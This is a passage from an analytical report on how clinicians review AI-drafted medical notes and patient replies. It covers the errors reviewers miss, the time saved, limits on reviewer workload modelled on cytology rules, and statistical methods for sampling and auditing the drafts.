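Edited notes also tend to keep the draft's wording. Song and colleagues measured overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that edited notes scored 0.83 against the AI drafts and 0.69 against notes the same physicians had written on their own. One of the six physicians was an exception, with edited notes at least as close to their own style as to the drafts. This could be harmless, since rewording a correct sentence gains nothing, but it means the draft largely determines what the note covers and how it is worded.

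Automation bias is different, because it depends on the reader thinking that a machine wrote the text. The best evidence for it comes from diagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the software made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and one in which wrong advice from a model misled even physicians with training in AI. Sánchez grades this evidence as a signal rather than a demonstration, because it comes from single studies or weak designs. Doctors can also rely too little on software. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

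None of the documentation studies isolates automation bias. To do that, researchers would have to give doctors the same faulty text and tell half of them that a colleague wrote it. The NYU Langone study comes closest, because the residents didn't know which summaries came from the model. If they couldn't tell, trust in a machine can't explain the extra fabrications they left in. But Small and colleagues concede that the residents may have recognised the AI text, and they list automation bias as one possible cause, along with the prompt, the way the tool processed the notes and the study's design.

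#### Rare errors

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their simulation relaxed because most of the drafts were sound, which is the vigilance decrement that AHRQ warns about. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every physician saw the same four errors in 18 drafts. A test would need to vary that proportion. Serious errors may well be rarer in practice, in which case physicians could be less attentive than they were in the simulation.

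Suppose 10% of a scribe's notes contain a serious error and doctors miss half of them, so that 50 in every 1,000 signed notes have one. An update then cuts the rate to 1%, but the doctors, now used to good notes, miss 90%. Only 9 in every 1,000 signed notes then have a serious error, and the figure would be 10 even if the doctors stopped reading the notes altogether.

Fading attention can therefore reduce the benefit of a better product, but is unlikely to cancel it. The review itself loses most of its value, since doctors in this example read 1,000 notes to catch a single error. They would also have trouble noticing if a later update made the scribe worse.

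#### Omissions

A reader can't spot an omission from the draft alone, and the ketoacidosis draft suggests that having the source at hand is not always enough either. The source was a patient message, far shorter than a hospital chart, but a physician could find that the draft's explanation, a stomach bug, fitted the symptoms well enough. To catch the error, physicians had to work out what the symptoms could mean before accepting that explanation, and 15 of the 20 did not.

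Omissions are common, but they are also the type of error with the least evidence on sign-off. The paediatric results concern additions and abbreviations. The Seoul team compared the omissions with the notes that physicians wrote without AI, so the study doesn't show how many omissions the same physicians corrected when they edited the drafts.

### From simulations to practice

O'Kane and colleagues have low confidence in the evidence on accuracy and clinical risk, partly because most of it comes from simulations and single sites. It isn't clear whether simulations overstate or understate how many errors clinicians catch at sign-off.

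Some features of simulated reviews make reviewers look worse at catching errors than they are. The residents at NYU Langone had never met the patients, and Small and colleagues acknowledge that the three-minute limit may have let more errors through. Physicians may also take less care because a mistake in a simulated message harms nobody. Other features make reviewers look better than they are. Participants have no patients waiting and know that somebody will examine their edits. The NYU Langone residents had also been trained in a quality standard that told them to look for fabrications.

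In both sets of results from real patients, clinicians caught a somewhat larger share of errors than the one-third that Biro and colleagues reported. The paediatric clinicians caught 24 of 44 errors across both types (55%), and the physicians who signed dictated notes removed about half. This doesn't show that doctors are more careful in practice, because the errors were very different and the paediatric clinicians were taking part in a trial.

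A clearer difference is that doctors in practice can ignore a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafted replies, and that nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. An error in a discarded draft never reaches the patient, so fewer faulty messages should go out than the simulation implies, even if doctors are just as bad at spotting errors in the drafts they use. The frequent editing is less reassuring, because clinicians in the paediatric trial edited 83% of drafts and still left most of the wrong abbreviations in place.

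Feedback from clinicians can make live use look safer than it is. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, a tool called MedAgentBrief drafted hospital-course summaries overnight, and physicians used them in 57% of discharges, TechTarget reports. Physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries and, according to epocrates, rated 88 as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. These ratings reflect only the problems physicians noticed, so an error they missed would not make a summary's rating worse.

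Even if clinicians miss half of the errors when they sign off drafts, records are not necessarily worse than they were before AI. The edited drafts in Seoul scored higher than the notes the same physicians wrote alone. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomised trial, also found that clinician-edited drafts generally scored higher than documents written by hand, although a document with a high score can still contain serious errors.

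### Source links and other aids

The transcriptionists who caught 91% of errors could check the text against the recording, so an obvious remedy is to make the source easier to reach. After their study, Small and colleagues worked with Epic to add citations to the tool, so facts in a summary now refer to the clinical note they came from. A physician who doubts a statement can open the note without searching the chart for it.

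This should make checking faster, but there is little evidence yet on whether it makes clinicians catch more errors. NYU Langone introduced the citations after the experiment and did not repeat it with them. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians could answer questions about patients with heart failure. That is a useful measure of whether a summary helps people find information, but it does not measure whether clinicians catch false statements in a text they are about to sign.

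The Stanford drafts also carried citations. Physicians reported no citation errors, but they often reported missing information (25%), their most common complaint, and factual mistakes (20%). Made-up content was rare (2%). A summary can cite the right note and still misstate its contents, and the citation only helps if the reader opens the note.

Links can do even less about omissions, because a fact that isn't in the summary has no link. Many of the missing items at Stanford were events that happened after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. Links also wouldn't settle most misread abbreviations, because a doctor who followed one back to "D/C" in the original note, for example, would still have to work out which meaning the writer intended.

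Training is the other common proposal. According to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review, NYU Langone advises that users need to know which types of error to expect from AI, as well as that it makes errors. This is more promising than a general warning because doctors already catch some types well and others badly. But it is untested, and the experiment in which physicians trained in AI followed wrong advice is a reason for caution. Small and colleagues say that disclaimers about hallucinations, and workflows in which clinicians attest that they have checked the text, also still need evidence.

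Clinicians could also form their own view before reading the draft, as Sánchez recommends for diagnosis. The physicians in Seoul had in effect done this when five of six removed the invented splint, but one error is far too little evidence to judge the approach. Writing even a short note first would also take some of the time the draft is supposed to save.

When clinicians reliably miss certain errors, it may be better to change the software than to ask them to check more carefully. The NYU Langone tool often put events in the wrong order because it had to work from summaries of summaries, and newer models can take in enough text to make that step unnecessary. A hospital that finds wrong abbreviations in its signed records could stop the model from expanding abbreviations, or let it expand only those on an approved list.

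## How much can one reviewer read?

Suppose a hospital produces 20,000 drafted notes a month and wants a second person to check each one. At 4.5 minutes per note, the checking takes 1,500 hours. A full-time reviewer who works 160 hours a month can check about 2,130 notes, so the hospital needs more than nine reviewers. The number of reviewers needed is proportional to the reading time per note and the share of notes checked.

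| Minutes per note | Hours to check every note | Reviewers for every note | Reviewers for 20% | Reviewers for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4.5 | 1,500 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3,333 | 20.8 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 31.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |

All the inputs here are assumptions. Twenty thousand notes a month is modest, since Cleveland Clinic's scribe has averaged more than ten times as many encounters. The 160 hours leave no time for breaks, meetings or writing up findings. If reviewers read for six hours of each eight-hour day, checking every note at 4.5 minutes each takes 12.5 reviewers.

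The 4.5 minutes is also assumed, and measured times for similar work are both shorter and longer. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians took an average of 5.1 minutes to review a drafted leaflet on jaw disorders. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a trial with 17 eye doctors in Kyoto, implies about 6.4 minutes for editing a discharge summary and 3.7 minutes for a referral. The emergency physicians in the Seoul experiment by Song and colleagues took a median of 32 seconds for a short discharge note.

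A reviewer who wasn't at the visit may need longer, because they also have to read the source. For the notes that Asgari and colleagues tested, reading the transcript too would mean reading nearly five times as many sentences. Just listening to a 15-minute recording would put a reviewer in the bottom row of the table.

Sign-off review spreads the work over many clinicians. A doctor who has 20 visits a day and spends 4.5 minutes checking the draft for each one spends 90 minutes a day on review. Whether that is a burden depends on how long the doctor would have spent writing without the drafts.

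### Review time and time saved

*The Burden of Reviewing LLM-Generated Content*, a perspective in NEJM AI by Joshua Ohde, Lauren Rost and Joshua Overgaard, disputes that keeping a human in the loop is a sufficient safeguard. According to OncoDaily's *Rural Cancer Care*, the Mayo Clinic team stresses the mental effort of reviewing and the accountability that shifts onto clinicians, and calls for more usable tools and shared responsibility. The perspective offers an argument rather than measurements, so it can't settle whether review takes more time than drafting saves.

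The case that AI drafts save time is weakest for replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) used software logs to follow 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system for ten months. They used only 19.4% of the drafts, although better prompts raised the figure from 12% to 20% over the study. Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for replies written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

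Reading unused drafts can easily cancel a saving of 24 seconds for each draft used. Of every 100 messages, 20 get a reply, and about four of those replies start from a draft (taking the 19.4% as a share of replies). At 24 seconds each, those four drafts save 96 seconds. A clinician who spends one second looking at each of the 96 unused drafts loses the entire saving. The drafts may not have caused the 24-second saving either, because clinicians chose when to use them and may have picked the simpler messages.

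In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated the amount of editing without timing anyone. The Dartmouth team collected 146,000 patient messages with their clinicians' replies. They set aside nearly all of them for training models and ran their tests on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. A language model compared each draft with a clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into that reply.

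The best commercial model the team tested was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. About 20% of its draft matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered about 43% of that reply. A clinician who wanted exactly their own reply would therefore delete four-fifths of the draft and write more than half of the message themselves. The team combined the two figures into one score and concluded that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%.

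A reply by another clinician would have reduced editing by only 24%, so this result is better than it sounds. The score includes differences in judgement and style as well as errors, and a busy doctor may be content to send a sound reply that they wouldn't have written. It also gives deletions and additions equal weight, although deleting a paragraph is quicker than writing one.

Some of the differences matter clinically. When a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea, the draft suggested adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Only 2% of drafts from models that the team had not adapted to the task included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies.

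Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, published in July 2026, warns that physicians may spend longer editing an AI draft than writing a reply themselves. The researchers have not yet measured this. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts help substantially only if doctors edit less than 30% of the content. He says colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

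The results are better for some other documents. In Seoul, drafts cut the median time for a discharge note from 69.5 to 32 seconds, although the doctors' earlier work on the same cases may have inflated the saving.

The Kyoto trial avoided that problem by randomising doctors to write with or without drafts. Doctors with drafts finished discharge summaries 59 seconds faster on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower. They took 53 seconds longer on referrals (95% interval from 7 seconds faster to 113 seconds slower). For a patient who needs both documents, the estimated saving is about six seconds. Everyone wrote the summary first, so the doctors without drafts may still have had the facts fresh in mind when they reached the referral, in which case a draft could save them little time.

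For AI scribes, most of the evidence points to a modest saving:

- In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors spent 72.6 fewer seconds on documentation per patient when they used a scribe, or about 24 minutes over a shift with 20 patients. The researchers compared past visits and did not randomise them.
- In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes. That is a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most participants reported saving hours a week.
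- *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes an evaluation with 3,442 physicians. Time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among scribe users, and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among non-users. The scribe can therefore take credit for only about 12 seconds per note.
- In the simulated visits of *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% of the visit. The visits themselves were not significantly shorter.

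Ekstrom cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, but the studies varied widely and were generally of low quality. Scribes probably save clinicians some time, even after review. For replies, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across studies, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

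These timings include only the checking that the clinicians chose to do. A doctor who signs without reading saves the most time, so a large saving does not show that thorough review fits into a working day.

### The legal limit for cervical screening

US law already limits how much one person may read in cervical screening, where laboratory staff search slides for abnormal cells. Under the federal laboratory rules in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and examining 100 must take at least eight hours. That is 4.8 minutes per slide, close to the 4.5 minutes assumed for a note. The 100-slide limit is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target. Someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50 slides, and slides examined at other laboratories count towards the same total.

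Within that maximum, a supervisor sets a limit for each screener and reassesses it at least every six months. The supervisor bases the limit on a second reading of 10% of the cases the screener called negative, and on a comparison of the screener's interpretations with the supervisor's own on slides that need confirmation.

The laboratory must also recheck at least 10% of all the gynaecological cases its screeners read as negative. It must select cases at random, include patients at higher risk of cervical cancer, and finish the recheck before reporting the results. Without this recheck, a laboratory would find it hard to tell whether a fast screener was accurate or careless.

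Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), a proposed text for laboratories in New York State, contains a stricter limit of 80 gynaecological slides in 24 hours, or six minutes per slide over an eight-hour day.

Laboratories also use machines that pick out the parts of a slide most worth examining. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that a slide counts as half a slide if the screener looks only at those parts and finds nothing abnormal, and as 1.5 slides if the screener then examines the whole slide. Another CAP Today article argues that the limits for machine-assisted screening are too high, because faster reading cancels out the machine's extra sensitivity, and that limits should allow for computer work and breaks. A hospital that uses software to highlight doubtful passages in notes could have the same problem if it also raises reviewers' quotas.

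### Volume and error in radiology and pharmacy

Studies in radiology and pharmacy link higher workloads to more errors, but they are weak evidence for any particular limit. In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) analysed 643 errors in brain and spine scans at one US academic centre from 2014 to 2020. The error rate per 1,000 scans was 1.34 on shifts with 19 or fewer scans, 1.88 on shifts with 20 to 28, and 2.6 on busier shifts. In a finer breakdown, it peaked at 3.03 on shifts with 67 to 90 scans. The paper calls this 226% higher than the lowest rate, but it is 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher.

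The team recommends a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift. The trend is credible, but the exact range is less so. The researchers chose the cut-off points that best separated high and low error rates in their own data, which tends to exaggerate the differences. They did not adjust for shift length or scan difficulty, and they detected only a fraction of all errors.

Speed alone doesn't explain the trend either. In an earlier study from the same group, errors were more common on busier shifts but also in scans that took longer to read (described in Medical Xpress, 2023). Difficult scans probably take longer and lead to more errors. A hospital that judged reviewers by minutes per note could therefore mistake a reviewer who is struggling with a hard case for a careful one.

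The best evidence on fatigue comes from breast screening, and it is reassuring. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) covers 360 experts who read mammograms from 1.07 million women in England. Their cancer detection rate did not change measurably as they read 200 cases in a row without a break of 20 minutes or more. They recalled fewer women for further tests as they went on (4.66% at the start, 3.24% by the 200th case), mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also sped up, from 74 to 55 seconds per case.

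These experts set their own pace and chose when to rest. A smaller experiment, *Take a break*, found that a break during a two-hour reading session reduced fatigue without significantly changing accuracy. Together, the results suggest that an hour or two of continuous reading isn't harmful in itself. They don't rule out the problem of rare errors described earlier, because screening experts are used to rare cancers from the first case of the day.

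Hospital pharmacists who check medication orders do work closer to reviewing notes, because they compare written instructions with what they know about the patient. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* covers 50 pharmacists and 1,887,751 orders over a year. The error rate rose with the number of orders each pharmacist verified per shift, and Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely?* (2015) reports that it was highest above 400 orders. But the study includes only 92 errors, all reported voluntarily. Staff may have missed many more, and the number they reported may have varied between busy and quiet shifts for reasons other than how many errors pharmacists made.

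### What transfers to generated text

The limits vary widely, even for work more uniform than reading notes. Ivanovic and colleagues cite two national guidelines for radiologists, one from the UK and one from Japan.

| Rule or guideline | Limit | Minutes per item at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rule for cytology | 100 slides in at least 8 hours | 4.8 |
| New York proposed text | 80 gynaecological slides in at least 8 hours | 6 |
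| UK radiology guideline, 2012 | 6 CT or MRI scans an hour | 10 |
| The same, for complex scans | 2 an hour | 30 |
| Japanese radiology guideline, 2022 | 4 scans an hour | 15 |

None of these rules covers AI-written text, and none of the studies above gives a numerical limit for reviewing it.

Applying a number from the table to clinical notes would make little sense. A slide or scan contains nearly everything the reader has to search, but an error in a note may only be detectable by checking the transcript or the chart. Notes also vary more in length. A two-line telephone follow-up and the summary of a three-week hospital stay each count as one document, although the second may take many times longer to check. Unlike laboratory screeners, the clinicians who sign notes also have to fit their reading around seeing patients.

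The method behind the cytology rule transfers much better to text, because it doesn't depend on what is being read. It combines a fixed maximum workload with a personal limit based on the reader's measured accuracy, and it requires someone to recheck work that the first reader passed.

### Designing a local limit

A hospital should time its reviewers on its own documents, with the source open, and time each type of text separately. Software logs are better than surveys for this, given how far clinicians overestimated the time that scribes saved them. The logs need to exclude time when the document was open but the reviewer was doing something else. The average time determines how many reviewers the hospital needs, but the slowest documents matter too, because reviewers will feel pressure to rush long notes if their quota is based on short ones.

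**Planted test errors.** Reading time doesn't show what reviewers miss. To check this in baggage screening, airports insert images of simulated weapons among the X-rayed bags, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe as standard practice. A hospital could mix test documents with known errors into a reviewer's queue, as long as it keeps them out of real patients' records. The test set should include omissions and wrongly expanded abbreviations as well as invented facts. It also needs some documents without errors, because otherwise a reviewer could score well by flagging everything.

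The hospital can then see whether reviewers catch fewer errors on busier days or late in a session. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. With 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. The hospital therefore needs months of results to set a limit for an individual reviewer, which fits the six-month cycle in cytology. Results for the whole team accumulate faster, so the hospital can use them to set a provisional limit. The results will probably overstate somewhat how many errors reviewers normally catch, because reviewers may read more carefully when they know about the tests.

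**Breaks.** Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that existing rules require breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport security. The mammography results are evidence against copying such short intervals. It seems more sensible to let reviewers choose when to rest, schedule enough time for it, and use the planted errors to check whether accuracy falls in long sessions. This may not apply to reviewers who read between patients, since they don't control their own pace.

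A hospital needs a rule for what happens when a reviewer reaches the limit. Auditors can leave the remaining documents for the next day, or record that they checked a smaller sample than planned. A signing clinician often can't stop, because the patient is going home and the next doctor needs the summary. The hospital then has to provide a second clinician, allow more time, or turn off drafting for the rest of the shift. If it does none of these, clinicians will probably keep signing and read less. The hospital could also produce fewer drafts, for instance by skipping messages that are unlikely to need a reply. In any case, it should count a person's reading across all clinics and duties, as the cytology rule does, and treat the limit as a maximum rather than a target.

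Suppose reviewers average six minutes per note in timed reading with the transcript open, and read for six hours a day, 20 days a month. Each can check 1,200 notes a month if their accuracy on planted errors doesn't drop at that pace. The hospital with 20,000 notes would need about 17 reviewers to check everything. With two, it could check 12%.

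## How many documents must be audited?

The number of documents an audit needs depends mostly on how rare the errors are, but also on how many errors the reviewers miss and how the auditor picks the documents. Two reviewers who read 2,400 notes a month can estimate the rate of a common error quite precisely, but they would have to read for more than ten years to support the lowest error rate that one vendor has advertised for its hospital summaries.

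### Drawing a random sample

In simple random sampling, every document has the same chance of selection. For the hospital with 20,000 notes a month, an auditor exports a list of the month's drafts from the scribe's log, numbers them and has a computer pick 300 at random. Reviewers then check those 300 notes against their transcripts. The auditor has to draw the sample before the hospital deletes the recordings. Nobody may swap a hard-to-check note for an easier one, because the hard notes may well contain more errors.

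Picking 300 notes here and there is no substitute for drawing them at random. *7 CFR Part 43*, the US agriculture rules on sampling in the Code of Federal Regulations, says that haphazard choice generally can't guarantee randomness, and recommends tables of random numbers to remove the bias in personal choice.

Suppose that 6 of the 300 notes contain a serious error. The best estimate of the rate is then 2%, or 400 notes in the month. An exact 95% confidence interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) runs from 0.7% to 4.3%. If the true rate were 0.7%, reviewers would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 6 or more such notes, and if it were 4.3%, they would have the same chance of finding 6 or fewer. The month could therefore plausibly include about 150 to 860 notes with a serious error.

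| Notes read | Notes with a serious error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.7% to 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| 2,400 | 48 | 1.5% to 2.6% |

Reviewers have to read roughly four times as many notes to halve the width of the interval. Increasing the sample from 100 to 300 notes narrows the interval considerably, while increasing it from 1,000 to 2,400 takes another 140 hours (at six minutes per note) and narrows it by a much smaller amount.

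### When the audit finds nothing

An audit that finds no serious errors does not prove that there are none. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to beds without heart monitors. After six months, 100 patients have been moved and none has been harmed. The risk is evidently low, but 100 patients are too few to conclude that it is zero.

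If *n* documents contain no errors, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true error rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The limit is 3% for the 100 patients and 1% for 300 clean notes. In a hospital that produces 20,000 notes a month, a 1% rate would mean 200 notes with a serious error each month.

The rule follows from the chance of drawing only clean notes. If a share *p* of notes contains a serious error, the chance that *n* random notes are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

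An auditor can turn the calculation around and ask how many notes to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one serious error:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The reviewers must check 59 notes to look for a problem that affects 5% of notes, 299 for one that affects 1%, and 2,995 for one that affects 0.1%. The two reviewers could therefore look for a 1% problem in under four days, but would need about five weeks for a 0.1% problem.

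This standard is only for detecting errors. A hospital that finds one error in 299 notes knows that errors occur but has a very poor idea of how often, since the exact confidence interval for the error rate runs from below 0.01% to nearly 2%.

### A percentage or a number?

The number of notes a hospital produces hardly affects how many must be audited. A random sample of 300 notes gives almost the same precision whether the hospital produced 20,000 notes or 240,000. The total matters only when the sample is a large part of it. For instance, reading 300 of 500 notes gives an interval a bit more than a third narrower than reading 300 of 240,000.

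A fixed percentage is therefore a poor way to set the size of an audit. Under a 5% rule, a clinic with 200 notes a month reads 10 of them, and a hospital with 20,000 reads 1,000. If neither finds a serious error, the clinic's true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 26%, while the hospital's could be no higher than about 0.3%. The clinic would do better to read all its notes for a while, or to combine several months into one audit.

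Setting the sample size as a percentage makes more sense when the purpose is to correct errors. Reviewers who read a random 12% of notes will on average come across 12% of the errors and leave the rest in the record, however precisely they have measured the error rate.

### Readers who miss errors

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer who reads a faulty note will notice the fault. If reviewers have a sensitivity of 60%, a 1% error rate looks like 0.6% to them, and the detection formula becomes *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.6 × 0.01). The required sample therefore rises from 299 notes to 498. If these reviewers find no faults in 300 notes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.7%.

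Planted test errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's sensitivity. For a reviewer who catches 16 of 20, the earlier range of 58% to 92% means the audit needs between 325 and 516 notes. Planning for 516 is safer.

For detecting a problem, it is more efficient to have one reader check more notes than to have two readers check each note. If two readers each catch 60% of errors and miss errors independently, together they catch 84%. The second reader reduces the audit from 498 notes to 356, but increases the number of readings from 498 to 712.

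Neither approach helps with an error that every reader overlooks, however large the sample. Reviewers with an average sensitivity of 60% may catch nearly all invented facts but almost no wrongly expanded abbreviations, so an auditor should work out sensitivity separately for each important type of error.

Reviewers also raise false alarms, and these matter more when errors are rare. Suppose reviewers flag 2% of notes. If they catch 60% of the notes with errors and raise no false alarms, the true error rate would be 2% / 0.6, or 3.3%. If they also flag 1% of error-free notes, it would be (2% − 1%) / (60% − 1%), or 1.7%. Having a second person confirm each flagged note removes most of this problem and takes little work, because few notes are flagged.

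### Several notes from one clinician

A hospital might select clinicians first and then read ten notes from each, perhaps to give them feedback as well. Ten notes from one doctor are less informative than one from each of ten doctors. A doctor may work in a noisy room, or use a template that leads the model to invent examination findings, so if one of that doctor's notes is bad, the others are more likely to be bad too.

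The design effect measures how much information the audit loses. With *m* notes from each clinician it is

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *r* is the correlation between notes by the same clinician (0 if they are no more alike than notes by different clinicians, 1 if they are all good or all bad together). With ten notes each and *r* = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the audit needs nearly twice as many notes for the same precision.

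| Assumptions | Notes to detect a 1% rate | Notes to detect a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect readers, unrelated notes | 299 | 2,995 |
| Readers with 60% sensitivity | 498 | 4,992 |
| The same, with ten notes per clinician and *r* = 0.1 | 947 | 9,485 |

The last row is a rule of thumb, since the design effect strictly describes the precision of an estimate. A hospital also doesn't know the true value of *r* until it has done an audit. The design effect would be 1.18 if *r* were 0.02 and 3.7 if it were 0.3.

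Hospitals can mostly avoid this increase in sample size, because a computer can fetch ten notes by ten clinicians as easily as ten by one. With two notes per clinician and the same *r*, the design effect is only 1.1. If the hospital draws notes at random from the full list and wants to describe only that month's notes, it doesn't need the correction, even if some clinicians appear several times.

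Ten notes are also too few to judge a clinician. Even if all ten are free of errors, the clinician's error rate could be as high as 26%, as with the small clinic.

### Sampling by specialty, language and risk

A simple random sample can easily miss a problem that affects a small group of patients. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 notes come from visits with an interpreter, and 10% of those contain a serious error. A random sample of 300 will include about six of these notes, and there is a 53% chance that none of the six contains a serious error.

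In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the documents into groups (strata) and draws a separate random sample from each. Medical text can usefully be grouped by specialty, language, document type or risk. Grouping by risk lets the auditor check more notes with a new prescription, for example, than notes for routine follow-ups. If an error affects 10% of notes from interpreted visits, a random sample of 29 of those notes has about a 95% chance of including at least one with the error.

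The auditor then has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all notes. Suppose reviewers read 300 notes from ordinary visits and find 3 serious errors (1%), and read 100 from interpreted visits and find 10 (10%). Combining the two samples gives 13 errors in 400 notes, or 3.3%. But interpreted visits make up only 2% of the month's notes, so the hospital's overall rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 1.2%.

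Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, used this kind of sample to test a rating scale, adapted from the PDQI-9, for AI summaries. They drew a random sample of 200 patients, stratified across 11 specialties, from UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin and Illinois. They also calculated in advance that each rater would need to complete at least 84 evaluations. They cite a review of 142 studies of how people evaluate language models in healthcare, which identified missing sample-size calculations as a significant gap. However, the 84 evaluations were for measuring how well raters agree. An audit of serious errors would need a different calculation, and usually more evaluations.

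Drawing separate conclusions about each group also requires reading more notes. To have a 95% chance of detecting a 1% rate in each of 11 specialties, a hospital would have to read 3,289 notes, even if its readers missed nothing. Most hospitals will have to accept a cruder check, such as reading 59 notes per specialty to detect a 5% rate, or 649 in total. They can also use software scores to choose strata, but this needs its own safeguards.

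### Notes that clinicians volunteer

Asking clinicians to send in notes for review is much easier than drawing a sample, but the notes they send can't be used to estimate an error rate. Suppose that 400 of the 20,000 notes contain a serious error and the clinicians notice half of them. They forward one in five of the notes in which they noticed an error, and one in a hundred of the rest. The reviewers receive 238 notes, of which 42 (18%) contain a serious error, about nine times the true rate of 2%.

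Suppose instead that the clinicians prefer not to share bad notes, and forward only one in a hundred of the notes that look fine to them. The reviewers receive 198 notes with 2 serious errors, or 1%. The same hospital can appear to have a rate of 18% or 1%, depending on why people send notes in. Collecting more volunteered notes makes the estimate look more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate of 2%.

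Auditing only volunteers' notes has a similar effect. Clinicians who sign up for a pilot may be keener on the product or more careful with it than their colleagues, so even a random sample of their notes supports conclusions only about the volunteers.

Volunteered notes are still worth reading because they can reveal a type of error that a hospital's review standard doesn't cover, and one alarming example may be reason enough to act. The auditor has to keep them out of the random sample, though.

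### Deciding whether a batch is acceptable

A hospital often needs a decision more than an estimate. For example, it may need to decide whether last week's notes can stand or someone has to check them all. Acceptance sampling is a method for such decisions. NIST, the US standards institute, stresses in *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page of its statistics handbook, that the method's main purpose is to decide about a batch, not to estimate the batch's quality. According to the same page, the US military originally used it to test bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have used them all up.

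The method divides documents into lots, which are batches produced under uniform conditions, so a week in which the vendor updated the model should count as two lots. The sample size is the number of documents that reviewers read from a lot. The acceptance number is the largest number of faulty documents the sample can contain for the lot to pass.

The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a plan for a lot of 1,000. Applied to a clinic's notes for one week, it works as follows:

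1. Draw 134 of the 1,000 notes at random and check each one against its transcript.
2. Count the notes that contain a serious error.
3. If there are three or fewer, pass the lot.
4. If there are four or more, fail it, read the other 866 notes and correct any errors.

The lot passes 96.6% of the time if 1% of the notes contain a serious error, and 7.8% of the time if 5% do. Plotting the chance of passing against the error rate gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. The table below gives the chance for error rates between 1% and 5%, and shows the consequences of reading every failed lot in full, calculated with NIST's formulas. It assumes that reviewers find and correct every error in the notes they read.

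| Notes with a serious error | Chance that the lot passes | Average number of notes read | Notes still faulty afterwards, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 160 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 73% | 370 | 1.3% |
| 3% | 41% | 640 | 1.1% |
| 4% | 19% | 830 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 8% | 930 | 0.3% |

The remaining error rate is highest when about 2% of the notes are faulty, because most such lots pass without a full review. Very bad lots end up cleaner than mediocre ones, since they nearly always fail and reviewers then read every note. This makes the workload hard to plan. At six minutes per note, reviewing takes 16 hours in a good week and 93 in a bad one.

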